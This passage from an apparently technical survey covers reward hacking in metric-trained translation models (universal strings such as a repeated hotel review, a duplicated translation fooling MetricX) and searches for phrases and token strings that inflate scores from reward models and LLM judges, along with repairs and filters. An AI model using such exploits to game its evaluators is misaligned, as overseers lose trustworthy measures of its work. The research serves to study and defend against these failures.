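| Japanese | 0.154 to 0.202 | 28.81 to 20.75 |

None of the models ended up producing meaningless text. Crowd workers compared 50 pairs of translations for each language except Romanian, mostly without being able to read the source. Over the three languages, they judged that the BLEURT-trained model conveyed the meaning better in 24 percent of cases and worse in 22 percent, and covered more of the content in 23 percent and less in 17 percent. The six-point difference in coverage is about nine translations out of at most 150, which could easily be chance, though Shu and colleagues call it a clear sign of improvement.

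They also read 40 translations for which BLEURT had risen sharply while a smoothed version of BLEU had fallen. They judged 25 better than before, 10 about the same and 5 worse. So a fall in BLEU often reflected different wording rather than worse quality, though the researchers were judging their own system.

### Collapse in English–German

Yan and colleagues tested more metrics and more languages. They trained models to translate between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish, in both directions, first by maximum likelihood and then by MRT with one metric at a time. Beam search supplied 12 candidates for each source. The metrics were BLEU, BARTScore, BLEURT, COMET, BERTScore (which compares the word vectors of hypothesis and reference) and UniTE (a learned metric that they used both with and without the source). Six translation directions and seven metrics, counting UniTE twice,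 gave 42 runs. From each run they kept the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) that scored highest on the chosen metric.

The table gives the changes for English–German relative to the model's scores before MRT. A fall of more than 100 percent means that a positive score became negative.

| Metric used in training | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET | Updates to peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
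| BLEU | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| BERTScore | +0.70% | +0.69% | +0.71% | +4.61% | 100 |
| BARTScore | −100% | −176.84% | −79.78% | −574.39% | 1,950 |
| BLEURT | −100% | −107.48% | +14.96% | −435.00% | 5,750 |
| COMET | −14.79% | −3.01% | +1.65% | +13.38% | 550 |
| UniTE, reference only | −31.69% | −11.51% | −0.37% | +2.66% | 400 |
| UniTE, source and reference | −39.08% | −15.27% | −2.39% | −4.28% | 600 |

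Training a translation model to maximize BLEURT raised its BLEURT score by 14.96 percent but cut its BLEU score from 28.4 to about zero. Among the model's translations of the 3,003 test sentences, Yan and colleagues found one hotel review 689 times and a version differing only in one capital letter 386 times, which together made up 36 percent of the output.

BLEURT scores a clumsy German hotel review at 0.8693 against the reference "123". The review praises the hotel's location twice and its staff twice, and it contains the non-word "hilfehilfsbereit", roughly "help-helpful". It still scores 0.8341 against an English sentence that wishes the reader sunshine. By comparison, the best English–German system at WMT 2022 averaged 0.779 on the same version of BLEURT, according to *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The review is therefore a universal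 string, a fixed text that raises a metric's score whatever the input or reference.

Yan and colleagues measured the repetition by the entropy of the output, $-\sum_j f_j \log_2 f_j$, where $f_j$ is the share of the output made up of text $j$. The 3,003 human translations have an entropy of 11.55 bits, the maximum for that many sentences, because they are all different. The output of the model trained on BLEURT has an entropy of 6.58 bits, the same as if it contained only 96 different sentences, each used equally often.

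Training on BARTScore produced a different kind of universal string. The German–English model's most frequent output, which occurred 141 times, was the word "Mallorca!" repeated over and over. The second most frequent, with 137 occurrences, was a shorter run of the same word. BARTScore averages the log-probabilities of the tokens, and after a few repetitions the next token is almost certain, so its log-probability is close to zero, the highest possible value. If a very improbable first word has a log-probability of −8 and each of 19 repetitions has −0.1, the average is about −0.5, and more repetitions would raise it further.

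### Why the language direction matters

BLEURT led to collapse only when the model translated out of English.

| Model trained on BLEURT | BLEURT | BLEU | COMET | Updates to peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | +14.96% | −100% | −435.00% | 5,750 |
| English–Chinese | +28.97% | −96.77% | −349.43% | 3,500 |
| English–Finnish | +2.19% | −51.22% | −8.02% | 1,400 |
| German–English | +0.36% | −1.27% | +2.58% | 100 |
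| Chinese–English | +1.65% | −7.05% | +11.99% | 550 |
| Finnish–English | +0.29% | −3.67% | +0.98% | 250 |

This explains why Shu and colleagues, whose models all translated into English, saw no collapse. Training on BARTScore did damage more broadly. It lowered BLEU by at least 98 percent in five directions and by 7.87 percent in Finnish–English.

Yan and colleagues attribute the hotel reviews to the training data. The WMT 2014 English–German corpus contains many reviews with nearly the same content, such as praise for a clean and comfortable room, so a model trained on it easily produces similar sentences. They suggest that BLEURT does not penalize such text because of biases in its own training data, which comes partly from the same kind of corpus.

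The corpus explains why the translation model wrote about hotels, but not why BLEURT scored the result so highly. The German–English model learned from the same corpus, with the same reviews on the English side, and training it on BLEURT did almost no damage. BLEURT may be more reliable in English than in German, but the experiments do not test this. Repeating the training with the reviews removed from the corpus would show whether BLEURT then favoured some other text. It probably would, because the English–Chinese model, which learned from a different corpus, also collapsed.

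Yan and colleagues attribute the collapse under BARTScore to the way the metric works. A metric that rewards text for being easy to generate will reward repetition, which translation models also tend to produce early in training. This explanation has better support than the one for BLEURT, because the formula itself favours repetition and the collapse occurred in nearly every translation direction, as expected if the cause did not depend on a particular corpus. The formula may also explain the size of the gains. For translation out of English, Yan and colleagues used only the probability of the output given the source, and BARTScore rose by 83 to 92 percent. For translation into English, the score also included the probability of the reference given the output, which repeating a word should not raise, and BARTScore rose by at most 39 percent. But they used different BART models for the two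 cases, which could also explain the difference.

### Adding word-level losses and other metrics

Yan and colleagues tried to prevent the English–German collapse by combining MRT with the ordinary training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MRT}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}.$$

The second term, the negative log-likelihood, is the sum of $-\log p$ over the words of the human translation. A model that outputs a hotel review for every source assigns almost no probability to those words, so this loss is very large. With $\lambda$ at 0.4 or 0.6, BLEU and BERTScore stayed level while BLEURT, COMET and UniTE rose. As Gehrmann notes, researchers had already used such combinations to keep models fluent when training them on lexical metrics.

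Stopping training early is a simpler alternative. Before the collapse, MRT on BLEURT alone raised the learned metrics more than the combined loss did, but lowered BLEU and BERTScore. Without human ratings, we cannot tell which model translated better.

The other repair was to train on the combined score of two metrics. The hotel review scores highly on BLEURT but very badly on BERTScore and COMET, so adding either one to BLEURT removes most of the incentive to produce it. Both combinations restored the entropy to 11.55 bits. This shows that the model no longer repeats itself, but entropy doesn't measure translation quality. Training on BLEURT and COMET together raised the COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5 percent. That is weak evidence of better translation, because COMET was part of the reward and UniTE is built on the same pretrained model as COMET.

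### Errors that spread when the reward has no reference

QE metrics are attractive rewards because they let developers train on any text in the source language, without human translations. He et al. used COMET-QE as the reward in a procedure close to the idealised one described above. At each iteration, the translation model produced 8 candidates for each of 1,024 sources, and they fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring candidate for each source. They tried two base models, LLaMA-2-7B and NLLB-200-1.3B, each with a group of well-resourced language pairs and a group of poorly resourced ones. In three of the four settings, the reward rose at some point in training while BLEURT, which they used to check quality, fell.

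In one Chinese–English example, two bad translations earned higher rewards than a correct one. The source is a heading about how to drink Red Label whisky. A correct translation received a reward of 2.84. The same translation followed by a list of invented advice on responsible drinking received 5.60, and a translation into German received 4.58. He and colleagues tracked translations in the wrong language and translations of implausible length, and found that both could stay rare for much of the training and then surge. The idealised calculation predicts this pattern, with the error reaching 6 percent after two rounds and 98 percent after four.

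Their repair was to detect these two errors directly. A program checks whether the ratio of the translation's length to the source's lies within an accepted range, and whether a language identifier recognises the target language. A candidate that fails either test receives a reward of minus infinity, so the model never learns from it. The effect was largest for NLLB with the poorly resourced pairs:

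| Direction | COMET and BLEURT before | Trained on COMET-QE | Trained with the penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Ukrainian | 83.1 and 70.2 | 85.2 and 72.5 | 84.5 and 71.3 |
| Ukrainian–English | 71.1 and 62.7 | 64.7 and 33.2 | 77.7 and 67.0 |
| Ukrainian–Czech | 73.2 and 61.5 | 70.5 and 29.7 | 83.1 and 70.3 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 57.3 and 43.4 | 73.8 and 30.1 | 72.0 and 55.1 |
| Average | 71.2 and 59.4 | 73.6 and 41.4 | 79.3 and 65.9 |

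The penalties raised average BLEURT from 41.4 to 65.9, well above its starting level. The benefit depends on the model, though, since LLaMA scored about the same on these language pairs without them (69.6) as with them (69.5). The penalties also catch only the two errors they define. He et al. acknowledge that fluent translations unrelated to the source can still get through, and that language identifiers are unreliable for languages with very little data.

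### A translation that supplies its own reference

Liu and colleagues found the same errors with a newer metric and a different training algorithm. They wanted to improve translation among 101 languages, many of which have hardly any human translations. Their algorithm, GRPO, samples 8 translations of a source and scores each one, then subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the translations that score above the mean more probable.

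With MetricX as the only reward, the model learned to write in the wrong language and sometimes to paraphrase the source. An English paraphrase of a sentence that the model should have translated into Chinese scored −0.66 on a scale from −25 to 0 (perfect). Like CometKiwi, MetricX does not check whether the output is in the target language.

A preliminary run with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, led to a stranger failure. After training on MetricX alone, the model wrote a translation, then a heading that announced a Chinese translation, and then the same translation again. It did this in every case. Liu and colleagues explain the behaviour by the way the metric receives its input:

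1. MetricX is a hybrid that can score a translation with or without a reference. During its training, some inputs consisted of a source and a hypothesis, and others also included a reference.
2. The metric receives these texts joined together as one sequence.
3. When the output contains the translation twice, the sequence has the form source, hypothesis, hypothesis.
4. The metric treats the second copy as a reference, finds that the hypothesis matches it perfectly, and returns a high score.

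The translation in their example is poor. It turns the name of the American gymnastics federation into that of a general sports association, yet it scored −2.91. The explanation fits the form of the output very well, but the example gives only the metric's score for two copies. A direct test would compare that with the score for one copy. The larger models, Qwen3-8B and LLaMAX3-8B, did not learn this trick.

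The repaired reward, called WALAR, adds two checks to MetricX. A language identifier examines the output, and if the language is wrong, the reward is −25. Otherwise the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \text{MetricX}(x,y) + 20\,F_1(x,y)$$

where $F_1$ measures how well the words of source and translation correspond. A separate multilingual model turns every word into a vector, and a source word and a translated word count as aligned if each is a sufficiently close match for the other. Precision is the number of aligned pairs divided by the number of words in the translation, so invented additions lower it. Recall divides by the number of words in the source, so omissions lower it. $F_1$ combines the two.

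The alignment score could also be exploited. A source word copied unchanged into the translation aligns perfectly with itself, so the reward was higher for sentences that mixed two languages, and the language identifier often failed to detect them. Liu and colleagues therefore added a program that finds passages in another language and removes them before the alignment is computed.

They then trained LLaMAX3-8B with different parts of the reward. In the table, spBLEU is a version of BLEU that counts pieces of words, and any output in the wrong language gets the minimum xCOMET score. Both scores are averages over translations into a set of representative languages.

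| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.67% | 83.0 | 18.81 | 69.46 |
| MetricX | 92.43% | 40.0 | 3.27 | 0.13 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79.1 | 13.71 | 72.95 |
| Full WALAR reward | 4.44% | 65.2 | 20.87 | 72.43 |
| Human translation | 0% | 62.0 | | |

The language check alone eliminated almost all the damage that xCOMET could detect, and the resulting model scored slightly higher on xCOMET than the one trained with the full reward. But its spBLEU was still below that of the original model, and its translations were 27 percent longer than the human ones. spBLEU seems to be the more accurate metric here. Adding word alignment brought the length close to that of the human translations, and spBLEU rose by seven points.

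The same conflict arose in choosing the weight of the alignment score. As the weight increased from 0 to 20, spBLEU on the validation data rose from 12.88 to 19.71, while MetricX worsened and xCOMET fell by about one point. At 25, all three were worse than at 20. Liu and colleagues chose 20 by spBLEU because training on one neural metric might have inflated scores on the others. That choice is not clearly right, since a weight of 5 gave an spBLEU of 18.32 and the best xCOMET score of all.

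They also optimized against the full reward less aggressively, by sampling 32 translations per source and fine-tuning the original model once on the highest-scoring ones. This raised average xCOMET over 1,414 language directions from 64.97 to 67.27, whereas reinforcement learning with the same reward raised it to 71.34. Repeated training can thus raise scores much more than a single round of selection, which is useful if the reward is sound but dangerous otherwise.

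Native speakers compared the final model's translations with those of the original. For Azerbaijani–Portuguese, they preferred the final model in 42 percent of cases and the original in 24 percent. For English–Kannada, they preferred the final model in 51 percent and the original in 10 percent. These ratings confirm that the complete method improves translation in these two directions, but they don't show how much each part of the reward contributed.

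### Training an adversary to find a reward model's errors

The studies above came across errors while trying to improve translation. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model for the sole purpose of finding errors. Their method, Adv-RM, targets the reward models that developers use to tune chatbots. It needs a second reward model for comparison. Let $R_1$ be the score from the target, $R_2$ the score from the second model, and $T(x)$ the average score that the target gives to ordinary responses to prompt $x$. The adversary's reward is

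$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) \quad \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x)$$

and otherwise a value low enough that the adversary always does better by meeting the condition. With $\lambda$ between 8 and 12, the adversary gains most from responses that the second model scores very badly, provided that the target still scores them above average.

This differs from maximising only the target's score, which often produces responses that are overrated but still good, with a minor quirk such as too much formatting. To compare the approaches, Bukharin and colleagues paired the responses they found with ordinary ones and asked four annotators, who did not know which method had produced them, which response was better. An attack counts as successful if the target scores the response found by the search higher and the annotators prefer the ordinary one.

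| Target reward model | Maximising the score | Adv-RM | What Adv-RM found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 20% | 100% | Responses that repeat the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 24% | 83% | Gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 18% | 79% | Text without punctuation |

Each figure is based on about 50 examples, but the differences are too large to be chance. Human annotators were essential because, as Bukharin and colleagues warn, such responses may also fool a language model used as a judge. When Llama 405B was the judge, the success rate against the 70-billion-parameter model was only 24 percent.

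They then used the errors to repair reward models of their own. They added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an ordinary response marked as better than an adversarial one. They trained a new reward model from scratch on this data and attacked it again. After two rounds the attack no longer worked. A chatbot trained on the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as one trained on an ordinary reward model. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed (83.3 before, 84.0 after), so a test of that kind would not have revealed the difference. The procedure took three times as much computation as ordinary training. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the results worse, possibly because the adversarial responses were too similar.

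The method could also be used outside chatbots. For translation, one could use BLEURT as the target and COMET for comparison, since they are built on different pretrained models. The attack failed after two rounds, but another adversary, or a comparison with a different second model, might still succeed.

### When training does not collapse

A collapse is strong evidence of a flaw in the metric, because even an untrained reader can see that a hotel review is not a translation of a news report. A stable run is much harder to interpret.

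COMET looks robust in the experiments of Yan and colleagues, who suggest that COMET and UniTE may be superior to the other metrics. But the COMET runs peaked after only 300 to 800 updates, while the English–German BLEURT run continued for 5,750. Of the 42 runs, eight peaked after more than 1,000 updates. BLEU fell by more than half in all eight, and by less than 40 percent in each of the other 34. More training would not necessarily have made COMET collapse, since runs last longer when MRT finds outputs that exploit the metric, and the COMET runs may have been short because it found none. The COMET runs do show that MRT, with 12 candidates from beam search and these particular starting models, did not reach outputs that kept raising the COMET score.

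Another search did find bad outputs that COMET scored highly. In He and colleagues' NLLB experiment, training on COMET-QE raised the average COMET score from 71.2 to 73.6 but lowered BLEURT by 18 points, and the outputs contained severe wrong-language errors. For Czech–Ukrainian, COMET rose by 16.5 points and BLEURT fell by 13.3. He and colleagues used a later version of COMET than Yan and colleagues did, and gave it a human reference in the right language for every sentence.

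The choice of generator also affects whether training exposes a flaw in the metric. NLLB collapsed when trained with a reward that did not harm LLaMA on the same languages, and in the WALAR experiments only the smallest model learned to copy its own translation. Testing a metric with one translation model therefore reveals little about the flaws that training another might expose.

Smaller errors can become more common without any collapse. Amrhein and Sennrich found that COMET hardly penalises wrong numbers, so training on COMET could produce more of them while every average score stayed level or rose. The 14.79 percent fall in BLEU after English–German training on COMET could come from harmless rewording, errors of this kind, or both. Determining which would require human ratings or a targeted count of the errors.

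Comparing metrics also fails if they all have the same defect. Yan and colleagues, who recognised collapse by the fall in the other metrics, acknowledge this limitation of MRT. Bukharin and colleagues report the same limitation for their adversary, which gets no reward for a bad response that both reward models score highly. To find such an error, someone has to read the trained model's outputs alongside the sources, even when every metric has improved.

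## Direct search for words and strings that raise a score

Training a translation model against a metric can find only texts that the model can produce. A direct search edits words or characters without a translation model, so it can also find texts that no translation system would produce, though a metric's errors on such texts may not matter.

### Search methods and the access they need

The most thorough method is to score every item in a vocabulary. For answers one token long (a token is a word or piece of a word), this covers every possible answer. But a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token answers, so searches for longer texts have to skip most of the possibilities.

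Greedy phrase building adds one word at a time. If $\delta_{1:l}$ is the phrase so far and $y_i + \delta$ is text $y_i$ with phrase $\delta$ attached, the next word is

$$\delta_{l+1} = \underset{w}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M(x_i,\ y_i + \delta_{1:l} + w).$$

Building a four-word phrase one word at a time from a list of 10,000 words takes 40,000 trials, while testing every possible phrase would take $10^{16}$. The word-by-word search will miss a phrase whose words raise the score only in combination.

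Word substitution edits an existing sentence. In mask-filling, the search hides a word and a language model proposes replacements that fit the context, which keeps the sentence fluent. Genetic algorithms keep a small population of texts, combine and alter the highest-scoring ones, then repeat the process.

All these methods need only the metric's scores, but they need many. Testing 40,000 phrases on 40 texts takes 1.6 million scores. Someone who has the metric's weights can use gradients to avoid most of this work. If $e$ is the vector that represents a token inside the metric, replacing the token with one whose vector is $e'$ changes the score by roughly $(e'-e)\cdot \partial M/\partial e$. One gradient calculation therefore gives an estimate for every possible replacement. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an algorithm first proposed for bypassing language models' safety training, uses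 these estimates to choose which replacements to try.

A searcher who lacks the target model's weights and can't get enough scores from it can run the search on a substitute model they control, then try the resulting string on the target. This works only if both models share the weakness.

### Small edits that cost too much

A search can also look for scores that are too low, rather than bad outputs that score highly. Huang and Baldwin (2023), in *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, did this for BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET by searching for small edits that lowered a translation's score as much as possible. They found overpenalizing, where a minor change lowers the score too much.

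They started from 19,000 German-to-English system translations from WMT 2012, 2017 and 2022, and rescaled each metric to a standard deviation of 1 on this data. A search succeeded if its edits lowered a translation's score by more than 1 and raised its perplexity by at most 10. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, here GPT-2, and the limit was meant to keep the sentence reasonably fluent. The table gives the share of the 2022 translations for which each search succeeded.

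| Kind of edit | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing words by mask-filling | 99.4% | 99.6% | 20.7% |
| Substituting words with a genetic algorithm | 70.8% | 75.1% | 11.8% |
| Deleting words | 43.8% | 34.2% | 52.8% |
| Changing characters | 9.1% | 6.6% | 9.6% |

These rates alone do not show that the metrics were wrong, because deleting a word may have ruined the translation. Huang and Baldwin therefore had people rate how well 2,800 of the edited translations and their originals preserved the meaning of the reference. In 25 of the 36 combinations of metric, year and search method, the metric's score fell significantly more than the human rating. In one example, changing "a large pot" to "a large casserole" lowered the COMET score by 2.44 standard deviations and the human rating by 0.95.

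However, the way the edits were selected biases the comparison. The searches kept only edits that lowered the metric's score by more than one standard deviation, so even a metric whose errors average zero would seem to overpenalize them, as in the optimizer's curse. The experiment shows that overpenalized edits are easy to find, but not that these metrics overpenalize edits in general. Amrhein and Sennrich found, for instance, that COMET penalizes a changed number very little.

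The metrics' correlation with human ratings fell most on the newest and best translations. On the 2022 data, the two most effective kinds of word replacement lowered it by more than 0.2 for BLEURT and more than 0.4 for COMET. Huang and Baldwin think this is because both metrics were trained on translations from earlier years.

Huang and Baldwin also tested BERTScore without human ratings. BERTScore can compare any two sentences, so they looked for edits that it rated as minor when comparing the edited translation with the unedited one, but as more serious when comparing each with the reference. Mask-filling found such edits for 160 of 4,000 translations. Some of these inconsistencies are small, because the limits for "minor" and "serious" were only 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations.

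### Symbols and fragments that pass for summaries

Mu and Lim (2022), in *Universal Evasion Attacks on Summarization Scoring*, searched instead for obviously bad texts with high scores. They attacked three metrics used to score summaries, BERTScore and the lexical metrics ROUGE and METEOR. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared word pairs, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. METEOR also counts synonyms and other forms of a word as matches.

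One method for raising lexical scores trains a network to predict which words of a news article will appear in its reference summary. A simple rule then joins these words in runs taken from the article. The resulting sentences break off in the middle.

For BERTScore, a genetic algorithm evolved a string of symbols with no letters or digits. It optimized the string first against one reference summary, then repeatedly against whichever summary the string scored worst on. After about five rounds, the string scored well against almost any summary, making it a universal string like the hotel review that BLEURT overrates. Mu and Lim then combined the symbols with the broken sentences. The symbols do not affect ROUGE, and BERT accepts only 512 tokens, so a long enough string of symbols keeps the broken sentences out of BERTScore's calculation.

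They compared these texts with the output of real summarizers on CNN/DailyMail, a standard collection of news articles with 11,490 test examples.

| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator (2017) | 39.53 | 17.28 | 36.38 | 33.1 | 86.44 |
| BART (2020) | 44.16 | 21.28 | 40.90 | 40.5 | 88.62 |
| SimCLS (2021) | 46.67 | 22.15 | 43.54 | 40.5 | 88.85 |
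| Symbols and broken sentences | 48.18 | 19.84 | 45.35 | 40.6 | 87.80 |

The meaningless texts had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores of all the systems compared. On BERTScore, they scored about a point below the best summarizer, but a single punctuation mark averaged about 89.2, above every real system. The six real systems were within 2.4 points of each other on BERTScore, so overrating one even slightly can change the ranking.

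These texts are so obviously not summaries that no human ratings were necessary, and they are easy to detect. Mu and Lim suggest rejecting texts with long runs of symbols, or checking the grammar. On 100 articles, their texts scored worse than the output of all six summarizers on a measure based on automatic grammar correction, but two of the summarizers scored lower than their texts on a measure based on parsing the sentences. Mu and Lim expect that if a metric had such defences, the search would have to produce fluent but false summaries, which people would then need to check.

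### Phrases that raise a language model's scores

In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) searched for short phrases that raise the score of any text they are attached to. They targeted language models prompted to assess quality. GEMBA uses this kind of judge for translation, and such judges also overrate the outputs they select.

They used two collections of machine-written text with human ratings. SummEval has 100 news passages with 16 summaries each, and TopicalChat has 60 conversations with 6 possible responses each. The procedure was as follows:

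1. Set aside 20 percent of the passages or conversations for the search, and use only two of the texts for each, which leaves 40 summaries or 24 responses.
2. Build a phrase of up to four words greedily, using scores from FlanT5-xl, a model with 3 billion parameters.
3. Attach the phrase to each text in the other 80 percent in turn, and compare the new score with the scores of the unaltered alternatives.
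4. Repeat the third step with Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, for which FlanT5 served as the substitute model.

The table shows how four-word phrases change overall quality scores, which range from 1 to 5. The rank is the average position of the altered text. Without the phrase, the rank would be 8.5 of 16 for summaries and 3.5 of 6 for responses.

| Judge | Summaries, score | Summaries, new rank | Responses, score | Responses, new rank |
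|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-xl | 3.73 to 4.74 | 1.03 | 2.93 to 4.63 | 1.07 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.74 to 4.44 | 2.30 | 2.32 to 3.09 | 1.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.92 to 1.83 | 10.46 | 1.57 to 1.61 | 2.98 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.76 to 3.52 | 9.48 | 2.57 to 2.36 | 3.79 |

On FlanT5 itself, the phrase put almost any text in first place. It transferred well to Llama 2, but it lowered both of GPT-3.5's average scores. Shorter phrases sometimes transferred better. The first three words of the dialogue phrase raised GPT-3.5's score from 2.57 to 3.61, but adding the fourth undid the gain. Raina and colleagues suggest that longer phrases fit the substitute model's quirks too closely.

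Phrases chosen to raise scores for a narrower quality, how well a response continues the conversation, transferred to every judge. Mistral's average score rose from 2.01 to 3.27 and GPT-3.5's from 3.02 to 4.32, or to 4.85 with just the first word. The paper prints the same continuity scores for FlanT5 as for GPT-3.5, which must be a mistake. They probably belong to GPT-3.5, because it was the only judge that gave whole-number scores, and each printed average is one that whole-number scores on the 48 test conversations could produce.

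The averages do not support Raina and colleagues' claim that transferred phrases can make Llama 2, Mistral and ChatGPT return the maximum score whatever the text, as Mistral never averaged more than 3.30. But an altered response could rank first without the maximum score. Mistral gave the unaltered responses about 2 for continuity, so an altered response with 3.27 nearly always came first.

Some of these judges were poor even before they were attacked. Mistral's scores for overall summary quality had a rank correlation of only 0.10 with human ratings, compared with 0.53 for GPT-3.5. Raina and colleagues also attacked UniEval, a metric trained specifically to evaluate summaries. The greedy search failed to raise UniEval's overall quality score, which fell from 0.80 to 0.73 with the best phrase, and raised its fluency score only from 0.74 to 0.77. This suggests that specialised training can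 help a metric resist attack, although testing one metric with one search method provides little evidence.

Many of the words the searches found are commonly used in assessments. A judge that receives the text and the scoring request in one prompt may fail to distinguish the text from comments about it. This would be similar to the failure of MetricX, which apparently treated the second copy of a translation as a reference.

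### Scoring one text against comparing two

A language model can also judge by comparing two texts and choosing the better one. Because such judges tend to favour the text in a particular position, Raina and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results. The same greedy search was far less effective against this kind of judge. With FlanT5 as the judge, four-word phrases raised the average probability of winning from 50 percent to between 51 and 57 percent.

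Judges that compare two texts may be harder to fool because the same phrase must work in both positions, making the judge answer "A" when the altered text comes first and "B" when it comes second. Raina and colleagues tested this explanation by fixing the order and searching again. The judge was at most slightly easier to fool, so most of the robustness must have another cause. They also suggest that in a comparison the altered text has to beat many different opponents, whereas a phrase that raises an absolute score only has to move the text into a region that the model handles badly.

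Part of the difference may come from the search. The greedy algorithm always adds the best available next word, even if every option makes the phrase less effective. For overall summary quality, the second word cut the probability of winning from 53 to 46 percent. A better search might find stronger phrases. However, GCG, which uses the model's gradients, hardly changed the results for comparative scoring and made the phrases for absolute scoring less effective.

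Ranking $N$ texts by comparing them in pairs also takes more judgments, $N(N-1)$ instead of $N$. Comparison alone cannot make a benchmark safe, because a constant, irrelevant answer can win benchmarks that use language models as judges.

### Filtering by perplexity

A language model should assign low probability to a string of unrelated words, so Raina and colleagues tried to detect altered texts by their perplexity. They computed perplexity with the base version of Mistral 7B and flagged every text above a threshold. Half of the test texts contained such a string.

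At the best threshold, the filter's F1 was between 0.70 and 0.82, depending on the phrase, compared with 0.67 for flagging every text. Raina and colleagues nevertheless call the filter fairly effective. For the four-word phrase aimed at overall summary quality, it caught 81 percent of the altered summaries, and 65 percent of the summaries it flagged were altered. Since there were equal numbers of altered and normal summaries, it also flagged about 44 percent of the normal ones. At these rates, if one summary in 100 contained the phrase, fewer than 2 percent of the flagged summaries would be altered.

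The filter is weak partly because perplexity depends on an average over all tokens, and four strange words barely change the average of a long text. Someone who knows about the filter can also search for phrases that pass it. Huang and Baldwin's searches had a perplexity limit built in and still succeeded on most translations for two of the three metrics, although those searches were trying to lower scores rather than raise them.

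### Scoring every one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) took ten open reward models that did well on RewardBench and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 256,000 tokens for models based on Gemma and 128,000 for those based on Llama 3.

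The top answers were mostly sensible, but they differed between models. Of two models from the same developer, one ranked "love" highest and the other ranked "freedom" highest. One model's lowest-scoring answers were mainly slurs and words for violence, while another's were mainly fragments of computer code. Both models also put ordinary names of minority groups near the bottom. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear too often in the rejected responses from which reward models learn what is harmful.

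They compared these preferences with 1.8 million choices that visitors to a website had made between pairs of items, drawn from more than 7,000 things, people and concepts. The models' rankings had an average Kendall's tau of 0.29 with the human ranking and 0.55 with each other. Visitors ranked "Black people" around 200th, while the models ranked it around 6,600th on average. The visitors are not a representative sample, and they also saw pictures, but neither seems likely to explain such a large gap.

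Even after allowing for how positive or negative a word is, more common words also scored significantly higher in 5 of the 10 models for the "greatest" question and in 8 for a question about the worst thing ever. How common a word is should not affect its score. Christian and colleagues think this bias comes from the pretrained language models that the reward models are based on, because those models learned to predict frequent words.

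The search for longer answers used GCG. On the "greatest" question, the best single token scored about 4.6 with one of the smaller models, whereas GCG found a three-token answer, an ordinary word with formatting marks around it, that scored 9.4. Among answers of up to about 20 tokens, the highest-scoring were ungrammatical mixtures of emphatic words, compliments and formatting. These searches covered only a few prompts, and most used one model, so they provide examples of what a reward model can overrate but don't measure how common such answers are.

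### Making two metrics expose each other

Maximum differentiation uses disagreements between two metrics to find out where each of them is wrong. Wang and Simoncelli (2008), in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, proposed it for models of human perception. Given two metrics $M_1$ and $M_2$, it looks for the two items

$$y^{+} = \underset{y:\ M_1(y)=c}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ M_2(y), \qquad y^{-} = \underset{y:\ M_1(y)=c}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ M_2(y).$$

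$M_1$ gives both items the score $c$, while their scores on $M_2$ are as far apart as possible. If people comparing the two see a clear difference in quality, $M_1$ fails to measure it. If they see none, $M_2$ is sensitive to something irrelevant. The procedure repeats with the metrics' roles reversed. The better metric is the one whose extreme pairs people can tell apart more easily.

Wang and Simoncelli demonstrate this with two measures of image quality, the mean squared error between the pixels of two images and SSIM, which compares the images' structure. They start from a distorted image and produce the images with the highest and lowest SSIM among those with the same mean squared error.

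An image can change by tiny amounts, so a search can keep one score fixed while it moves the other. Text changes in whole words, so a search can rarely keep a score exactly fixed. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, 2022) therefore adapted the method for text by replacing words in eight-word sentences to make them as improbable as possible under one language model, while keeping them at least as probable as the original under another. The researchers then asked 100 English speakers which of two sentences they would be more likely to encounter.

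The nine language models ranged from counts of word pairs to GPT-2. On random pairs of natural sentences, all nine predicted people's choices about equally well. On pairs chosen or constructed to make two models disagree, GPT-2 predicted people's choices best and the simplest models did worse than chance. GPT-2 also made striking mistakes. It assigned a far higher probability to "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" than to "You can reach his stories on an instant", but all ten people who saw this pair chose the second sentence.

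Golan and colleagues paired edited sentences with the natural ones they came from. People usually preferred the natural sentence, even when a strong model gave the edited one at least as high a probability. Metrics such as BARTScore and Prism-src score a text by its probability under a model, and the search found awkward sentences that this kind of score would not penalize.

A simpler version leaves the texts alone and selects the pairs on which two metrics disagree most. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, applied it to ten reward models. They collected five responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a pool of 20 language models, and rescaled every reward model's scores to between 0 and 1. For each two reward models $A$ and $B$, they selected the ten pairs of responses with the largest value of

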